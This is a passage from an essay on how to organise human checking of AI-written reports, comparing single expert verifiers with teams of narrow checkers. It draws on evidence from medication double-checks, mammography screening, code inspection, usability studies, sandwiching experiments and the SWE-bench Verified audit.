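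In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors did not see what the first had marked. Cymek found no loafing. People in teams spent about as long on each image as people alone, and the teams found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for one person. Based on the inspectors' individual results, teams would have found about 73% if the two inspectors' misses had been completely independent, so the misses had little dependence. The inspectors were strangers who never communicated, and the main thing they shared was the images.

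The teams took 15.3 seconds per image in total, though, compared with 8.0 for people working alone. By the detection formula, one person who searched for as long as a team would have found about 62%. The teams' extra nine points may be partly chance, because both groups of inspectors did somewhat better individually than the people who worked alone. The experiment shows that a second inspection increases detection, but it didn't test whether two people find more than one person does in the same total time, because no participant searched alone for 15 seconds per image. The teams also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

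In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be perfect for three-quarters of the session and then stop, which left nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, which was significantly less than first inspectors (8.9 seconds) but not significantly different from people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter, second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine targets and people working alone found 3.2, so seeing a partner's verdicts seems to have done little harm in this experiment.

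They did more harm in an earlier pair of experiments that Cymek describes, where people were also doing other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings cut their own checking substantially, while those who saw no ratings did not. In a proofreading study she also describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

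Hiding checkers' verdicts from one another probably matters most when checkers are busy and their colleagues are good, conditions many organisations would consider normal. It also takes very little effort until the organisation has to settle disagreements.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them, but what the second nurse does varies a lot. In an independent check, the nurses work out the dose separately. In a primed check, the second nurse learns the first one's answer beforehand, for instance by hearing "this is five millilitres, isn't it?" Both kinds of check leave two signatures on the chart. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, warns that a recorded double-check may not have been independent or attentive. The reasons it gives for nurses not following the procedure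 include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with planted hazards, participants correctly identified or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but they carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other steps.

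The evidence on whether double-checking works is unclear. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review did not define or measure how closely nurses followed the procedure for checking independently, so the double-checks they studied may have differed little from single checks. However, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, links double-checking with lower odds of harmful medication errors. The audit can't show that the second check caused the difference, since staff may double-check some medicines and patients more than others.

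Both problems could easily arise with AI-written reports. An organisation can't tell from two names on a form whether the second person opened the source. It would get better evidence by asking each checker to write down the figure they found there before seeing anyone else's, which takes a few seconds.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening is a better test of replication, because two radiologists can each read the same X-rays in full. Only about three to five women in every thousand screened have cancer, so a single reader could easily miss one. The findings Cymek summarizes are mixed. Some studies found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and another found that a high rate of false alarms outweighed the benefit of finding more cancers. In one study, hiding the first radiologist's result from the second slightly increased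 both detection and false alarms.

A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), has since tested whether every woman's mammogram needs two readers if AI helps choose which ones get a second. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

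The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and some that developed later. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did show this, so the difference of 11 women is weak evidence that AI support was better.

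Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work and a 29% increase in cancers detected at screening. If standard reading takes two readings per woman, the AI-supported group needed about 1.1. So the hospitals used less of radiologists' attention without missing more cancers, mostly by dropping second readings that were unlikely to find anything.

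The trial's result is evidence against a strict budget view, in which only more human minutes would find more errors. But the trial did not compare one radiologist with two. The AI system also contributed information, and the trial doesn't show how well a single reader would do without it. The result supports using a second checker selectively when an organisation has a good way of estimating risk. For AI-written reports, nobody seems to have a risk score tested on anything like 50,000 cases.

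### Rare errors and repeated questions

A narrow role removes the temptation to rely on a colleague, but it can dull attention in other ways. For example, people tend to miss things they seldom find. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others have studied this low-prevalence effect in visual search, and it is a concern in cancer screening and airport security.

One explanation comes from signal detection theory. Suppose a checker has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and wants to be right as often as possible. If a share s of the items is faulty, the best cutoff lies ln((1 − s)/s)/d′ above the midpoint between the average sound item and the average faulty one. As faults become rarer, the checker should therefore require stronger evidence before failing an item.

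| Share of items that are faulty | Faulty items missed | Sound items failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 53.9% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90.3% | 0.05% |

The checker is equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones in every row. When 1% of items are faulty, passing nearly everything gives the highest accuracy. Real people probably don't adjust this far, and detection will fall less for errors that are obvious once someone looks at them than for doubtful ones.

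Trust in the system that produced the work has a similar effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people who monitored an automated system caught fewer of its failures when it was more reliable. A better AI system would therefore give checkers fewer errors to find and make them more likely to miss each one.

Splitting the task does not make errors much rarer on average. In the invented case, the senior has 12 errors to find in 600 minutes, or one every 50 minutes. The 20 narrow checkers have nine local errors to find in the same total time, or one every 67 minutes. But some kinds of error are rarer than others. If false citations turn up in every report and wrong units in one report out of 50, a person who spends half an hour per report checking units meets one error in 25 hours of work. A senior who looks for both kinds would keep finding false citations,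 and so would have a reason to stay suspicious.

Repetition may also reduce attention. Swain and Guttmann say that operators scan a control panel most actively at first, then their chance of noticing an abnormal display falls rapidly and levels off. They attribute this to both fatigue and expectation. In Cymek's first image experiment, people sped up from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last, but the number of targets they found didn't fall significantly. Some of the speedup may have come from practice. Half-hour shifts probably limit fatigue well enough, but they don't help if a checker expects to find nothing.

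### Keeping people alert

Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags so that screeners see threats more often. An organisation can plant errors in its checkers' work for the same reason. If one citation in 100 is false, adding ten more false ones raises the share to 10% and the workload by a tenth. In the calculation above, this raises the chance of catching the original false citation from about 10% to 46%, but it also raises the number of false alarms among the 99 sound citations from almost none to about two. Both increase because planted errors make checkers more willing to object without making them better at telling good citations from bad ones.

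Checkers may learn to recognise planted errors, particularly if one person invents them all instead of copying real mistakes. The organisation needs to record every error it plants and, before it releases the report, check that it has removed them all.

An organisation can also use planted errors to measure dependence by having two checkers review the same ones separately. Suppose each checker misses 20 of 100 planted errors. If their misses are independent, about four errors should be missed by both. If 12 are missed by both, the second checker missed 60% of what the first missed, which is the formula's value for high dependence at that miss rate. The organisation would then do better to change the second checker's evidence or training than to add a third checker.

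Rotating people between kinds of check might also help, though direct evidence is hard to find. Whaley and Kelly suggest that anything that gives people a fresh look can break a fixed mindset, such as a shift change or even a restroom break. But a checker who switches every day loses some of the speed that comes with practice. Someone who checks units could spend every other week on citations, where errors are more common, and keep both skills.

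The control-desk experiments provide better evidence for individual responsibility. One named person should be responsible for each item and learn afterwards which errors they caught and missed. If two people check an item, each should get their own results.

A limit on daily load protects the attention that each item gets. US federal rules limit a cytology screener, who looks for abnormal cells on microscope slides, to 100 slides in 24 hours, with a proportionally lower limit for anyone who works less than eight hours. A full load in an eight-hour day allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Screeners may still use that time badly, but the rule stops a laboratory from halving the time per slide whenever twice as many slides arrive. The software company that He and colleagues studied had no such limit when the load on its reviewers doubled. An organisation that checks reports could find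 its own limit by gradually raising the load until checkers start to miss more planted errors.

### A rule that counts people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face on camera with a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. The Act's rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include this requirement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

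Separate verification should prevent one person from just signing below the other's name. But the article sets no minimum time, so two people could look at the same poor photograph for ten seconds each. Suppose an examiner who works alone for five minutes recognises 90% of false matches. Two people with ten seconds each would recognise only 14% by the detection formula, even if their misses were independent. The pair would meet the requirement for two people, although the single examiner would give far better protection.

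## Running a comparison at equal attention

Nobody seems to have given the same AI-written reports to a senior verifier and to a team of narrow checkers, held total minutes equal, and counted the errors each found. A laboratory could run this experiment, but it would need more errors and more people than one might expect.

### Five arrangements

Each arrangement gets 600 person-minutes per report.

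| Arrangement | Who checks | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, free | One senior | As the senior likes |
| Senior with the list | One senior | Through a written list of checks |
| Partition | 20 narrow checkers | Each answers different checks from the same list |
| Replication | 5 narrow checkers | Each goes through the whole report with the whole list |
| Mixed | 16 narrow checkers and a senior | The checkers answer the list, and the senior has 120 minutes for the rest |

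Replication uses five people because 20 people with half an hour each could hardly read a long report.

The second arrangement, the senior with the list, is easy to leave out, but the result is hard to interpret without it. Suppose the senior finds 60% of the errors without the list and the partitioned team finds 70%. If the senior finds 71% with the list, the list probably made the difference, and the organisation can give it to the senior. If the senior still finds 60%, the gain came from the people on the team, perhaps because they had practised or were less tired.

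Replacing a senior verifier with 20 narrow checkers changes both the skill and the number of people. A laboratory with the resources for a sixth arrangement could train one person in every check and have them work through the list alone.

### What to hold fixed

Everyone should judge the same claim, which the laboratory writes before the experiment starts. They also need the same records, such as session logs and cited sources, and the same tools, including any AI assistant. If only the narrow checkers have an assistant, they can ask it what chapter 2 says and recover the context they lost when the task was split.

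The 600 minutes include everything in the attention ledger described earlier, from reading in to a share of the training. The time spent writing the list should count toward the 600 minutes for the two arrangements that divide it among checkers and for the senior who uses it. If a senior finishes early, the laboratory should record the minutes used.

Random assignment matters for people as well as reports. Nobody should see the same report twice, so each report needs different people in each arrangement. A senior can work with the list on some reports and without it on others, but should do the reports without the list first, because they would remember its questions after using it.

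The laboratory should also write down in advance whose results it will exclude and how it will combine the verdicts. Ought made these decisions only after seeing its data.

### Planting the errors

The method for measuring a senior's miss rate works here too, with one addition. The person who plants the errors and the person who writes the list of checks must not see each other's work. Otherwise the list will fit the test better than it would fit real work.

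Some reports should contain no planted errors, and somebody has to confirm that they are sound, so that the comparison can measure how often each arrangement rejects sound work. Participants will also find mistakes that nobody planted. A panel that doesn't know who raised each objection should judge these, and every arrangement should be scored on the confirmed ones.

The comparison needs to report local and cross-part errors separately, because which arrangement finds more errors can depend on the mix. Suppose checkers who each take one part find 90% of local errors and 10% of cross-part ones, while the senior verifier finds 70% and 60%. With nine local errors and three cross-part ones, the checkers find 8.4 on average and the senior finds 8.1. With six of each, the checkers find 6.0 and the senior finds 7.8. An organisation that knows its own mix can work out which result applies to it.

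### Several budgets

Comparing the two arrangements at a single budget can also mislead. The table below assumes that everyone needs six minutes to get familiar with the material, that the senior verifier finds local errors at the earlier rate of 0.005 per minute, and that narrow checkers work 1.5 times as fast.

| Total minutes | Senior finds | 20 checkers find | Checkers with 30 minutes each find |
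|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 51% | 20% | 59% (5 people) |
| 300 | 77% | 74% | 83% (10 people) |
| 600 | 95% | 97% | 97% (20 people) |

The curves for 20 checkers and the senior cross at 348 minutes, so a laboratory that tested only one budget would favor the senior at 300 minutes and the checkers at 600. But if a smaller budget means fewer checkers instead of less time for each, the checkers are ahead in every row. The laboratory has to decide whether to vary the number of checkers or the time each one gets.

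Results from the first 150 minutes of a longer session can't stand in for results from a 150-minute session, because someone with ten hours may spend the first two reading without objecting to anything. Each time budget needs its own runs, and participants need to know their limit.

### A study with three conditions

Zhang and colleagues propose a smaller human study, which they have not run. Each participant reviews a claim in one of three ways:

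- **One-shot review.** The participant checks the whole claim at once.
- **Local review of fixed evidence.** The participant works through small checks, with the evidence already collected and indexed.
- **Local review with evidence on request.** The checks and the pool of evidence are the same, but the participant has to ask for each piece.

All three conditions use the same total human attention, including the time people spend choosing questions and finding evidence. The claims are matched, and the researchers would assign participants at random within groups of similar expertise. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of dividing the task, and comparing the last two shows whether asking for evidence is better than having it laid out.

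The main measurement is how false acceptance and false rejection change as participants do more checks within the same budget. Zhang and colleagues would also record which checks each participant did and why they stopped. If longer reviews reject more true claims, researchers can use these records to see whether the evidence was missing or the participant misread it.

This design would test one assumption behind their theorem, that people find smaller checks easier to do correctly. But each participant works alone, so the design leaves out shared blind spots, loafing and the effort of combining verdicts. Its first comparison resembles the one between a free senior and a senior with the list. A laboratory could run that part first and add teams only if dividing the task seems to help.

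### How many errors are enough?

Suppose the laboratory wants to tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of seeing the difference if it is real. The number of errors needed in each arrangement is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.8 and 0.7, n is about 293.

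That figure treats every error as an independent test, but errors in the same report are not independent. All the errors in a confusing report are a little harder to find, and a careless reader misses more errors of every kind. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, analysed 88 code inspections at the telecommunications company Lucent. The reviewers, the code and its author accounted for much more of the variation in defects found than the structure of the inspection did.

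The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per report and ρ measures how alike the results within one report are, from 0 to 1. With 12 errors in each report, it gives these numbers:

| ρ | Errors per arrangement | Reports per arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 293 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 454 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 615 | 52 |
| 0.20 | 938 | 79 |

The table assumes that a different senior or team checks each report. If a few seniors check everything, extra reports soon stop helping. Results from k seniors are equivalent to results on at most k/ρ independent errors, so with five seniors and a ρ of 0.05, the limit is 100. The laboratory would learn too little about seniors in general, even though it would learn a lot about those five. It needs at least 15 seniors. With 20 seniors, each would have to be tested on about 52 errors, which takes more than four reports.

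Using the same reports in every arrangement can reduce the number of errors needed, because some errors are hard for everyone. If 15% of the errors are found only by one arrangement and 5% only by the other, about 155 errors are enough, before correcting for errors that share a report or reader.

Cross-part errors need a separate sample-size calculation. Each report has only three, so collecting 293 takes 98 reports. But the two arrangements may differ much more in how often they catch these errors, and about 23 errors per arrangement are enough to tell a 60% detection rate from a 20% one. For false alarms, telling a 2% rate from a 5% rate requires about 588 sound passages per arrangement.

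The budget view predicts no difference between the two arrangements, but finding none in a small experiment is weak evidence for it. If both detection rates are near 75%, the laboratory needs about 321 independent errors per arrangement to show that they are within ten percentage points of each other, and about 1,285 to show that they are within five.

The checking alone takes 2,600 person-hours for 52 reports, one budget and five arrangements, and few laboratories would start with an experiment that large. A sensible first experiment might compare only the free senior, the senior with the list and the partitioned team, on documents that take two hours to check.

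### Four ways to get the wrong answer

Researchers can easily make the mistake of not counting reading-in time. If they brief the 20 checkers for six minutes each before starting the clock, the team gets 120 extra minutes, a fifth of the allotted time. At the earlier detection rates, that nearly halves the number of local errors the team misses. The mistake can also favour the senior verifier, who may already know the AI system's earlier reports.

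A second mistake is to use a senior's verdicts as the answer key. Suppose a report has 12 errors. The senior finds eight, and the checkers find nine, including three that the senior missed. Scored against the senior's verdicts, the checkers appear to have found six of eight errors and raised three false alarms, while the senior appears perfect. The checkers actually found 75% of the errors and the senior 67%.

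Planted errors can also be so easy that both arrangements catch nearly all of them. Telling a 98% catch rate from a 97% one would then take about 3,800 errors per arrangement. A short pilot should show whether people miss enough errors for a comparison. If they don't, the laboratory can replace the easiest errors or shorten the budgets.

An average detection rate can hide rare but serious misses. Suppose ten of 300 planted errors would reverse a report's conclusion. One arrangement finds 240 errors, including four of the ten, and the other finds 210, including nine of the ten. Most organisations would want the second, although its detection rate is ten points lower. But with only ten serious errors, the difference between finding four and finding nine just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If serious errors are the main concern, the laboratory has to plant far more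 of them.

### A quick look at every slide

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have compared two ways of rechecking slides that a first screener passed as normal. They can fully rescreen a random tenth or take a quick look at all of them. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of the quick look, seven of which also had data on full rescreening. Full rescreening was more sensitive on the slides it covered. But a quick look at every slide would find 4.7 times as many additional abnormal slides as fully rescreening a tenth, and 7.9 times as many with high-grade lesions, the more serious kind.

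The two methods don't take equal time, so this is weaker support for spreading attention thinly than it seems. In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008) timed the quick look as done at a public laboratory in São Paulo. Screeners had 60 seconds to read each slide, but recording the result and changing slides brought the total to between 1.5 and 4.25 minutes per slide, so the overheads often took longer than the reading.

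Utagawa and colleagues say a full screening of a conventional slide takes six to seven minutes, but they did not measure this themselves. On these timings, a quick look at every slide takes roughly 2.3 to 6.5 times as long as a full look at a tenth of them. Based on the pooled results, the quick look therefore finds between 0.7 and 2 times as many abnormal slides per minute. For high-grade lesions, the ratio is 1.2 to 3.4.

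The counts from São Paulo are less favourable to the quick look. By these timings, it took between 77 and 217 hours to cover 3,067 slides and found 77 abnormal ones, five of them high-grade. Full rescreening of 370 slides would have taken about 40 hours and found 22 abnormal slides, four of them high-grade. The quick look also sent 297 slides for conventional screening, which took further time. Four and five high-grade slides are too few to settle the comparison, but an advantage in slides found can shrink considerably when checking time is counted.

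Trained screeners do the work in both methods, so the comparison provides evidence about how thinly to spread attention but little about who should do the checking.

### Team size in code inspection

The 88 inspections at Lucent come from *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997). Over 18 months, professional developers inspected new code for a compiler. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of code. One team inspected some pieces, and two teams working separately inspected others.

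Teams of two found as many defects as teams of four for the same amount of code, and single reviewers found fewer. The larger teams used more person-hours, so the comparison doesn't hold attention equal, but it suggests that the third and fourth reviewers added little.

Another comparison in the experiment comes closer to equal attention. Two separate reviewers took about as much effort as one team of two, and two teams of two took about as much as one team of four. Splitting the team did not change the number of defects found in either case. This is what the budget view predicts, although all the reviewers were experienced developers with the same general task.

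In most teams, no two reviewers listed the same defect, so duplicated findings would not explain four people doing no better than two. Porter and colleagues found that larger teams discarded more of the reported issues at their meetings, and suspected that some of these were real defects. If so, a team can find an error and then lose it when it combines its reviewers' verdicts.

Planted errors would have avoided two weaknesses in the experiment. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so nobody could calculate a miss rate, and the count gave minor and serious defects equal weight. The experiment also included only 26 inspections by a single team of two and 13 by a team of four, which is not much evidence that the two team sizes are equally good.

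### Novices and specialists on the same task

In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) compared people with different amounts of expertise. The participants read a printed dialogue in which a bank's telephone system lets a customer enter all the details of a $1,000 transfer before saying that the customer isn't allowed to make transfers. The dialogue had 16 faults, such as asking for the amount in cents.

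| Group | People | Average share of faults found by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science students | 31 | 22% |
| Specialists in user interfaces | 19 | 41% |
| Specialists who also knew telephone systems | 14 | 60% |

Nielsen then pooled the findings of randomly formed groups. Five students together found 51% of the faults, fewer than the average specialist in telephone systems found alone, and groups needed 14 students to pass 75%. Two or three of the best specialists found 81% to 90%. If everybody spent about the same time on the dialogue, the students used several times as much attention and found fewer faults.

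The students did so badly partly because the faults differed in difficulty. If each student had a 22% chance of finding any given fault, independently of the others, five would have found 71% of the faults on average. But about two-thirds of the students noticed each of the two most obvious faults, while none noticed that the system switched between "press" and "enter". More such students would probably not have helped much with finding that inconsistency.

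This is good evidence against replacing a specialist with a few untrained people who all do the same job, but much weaker evidence against using checkers who each look for one kind of fault. The students had no training in usability, and each looked for every kind of fault. Someone who had practised one check, such as whether the system uses the same word for the same action, might well have caught what all 31 students missed.

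The study also shows that an expert's answer key can be incomplete. Nielsen's own list had only ten of the 16 faults (63%), close to the average for the best group. He added the other six after reading what the participants had found. If he had treated his first list as complete, six correct findings would have looked like mistakes.

### Non-experts measured against experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed a related design for AI safety research called sandwiching. It uses a task where an AI system is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the system without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. This design is useful for comparing checking arrangements because the experts who score the work had no part in it.

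*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first experiment of this kind, with existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions from specialised subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. Participants who could question an AI assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

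So non-experts working with an unreliable system can do better than the system does alone. However, the experiment didn't test experts given the same number of minutes, and only five people worked on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task for doing too well without help. These two scored 84% and 89%, compared with 57% and 49% for the others. The exclusion made sense for studying people who know less than the AI system, but an organisation comparing teams should include such people, since it might hire them.

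### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI developers have used to compare their models. In each task, a model must fix a real problem in an open-source program, and automated tests check whether the fix works. To choose the tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks from an earlier set, with three developers judging each task separately (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

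The developers answered a few set questions, mainly whether the description was clear enough and whether the tests would accept any correct solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one serious objection was enough to remove a task. This process removed about 68% of the tasks. It resembles replication with narrow questions and rejection on any failure, except that the checkers were professional programmers.

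In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the set the developers had approved was faulty. If every task the developers removed in 2024 was faulty, and both reviews applied the same standard, the developers missed at least 7% of the faulty tasks.

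The audit can't show that short, separate checks fail on difficult work. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models often failed them, so faulty tests were overrepresented, just as wrong answer keys were overrepresented among the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The two rounds of checking also used different amounts of attention. At least six engineers examined each task in the audit, twice as many as in 2024, and they already knew where to look from the models' failures, whereas a developer in 2024 had to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject. No senior verifier screened the same 1,699 tasks in the same total time, so we don't know whether one would have let fewer than 82 faulty tasks through.
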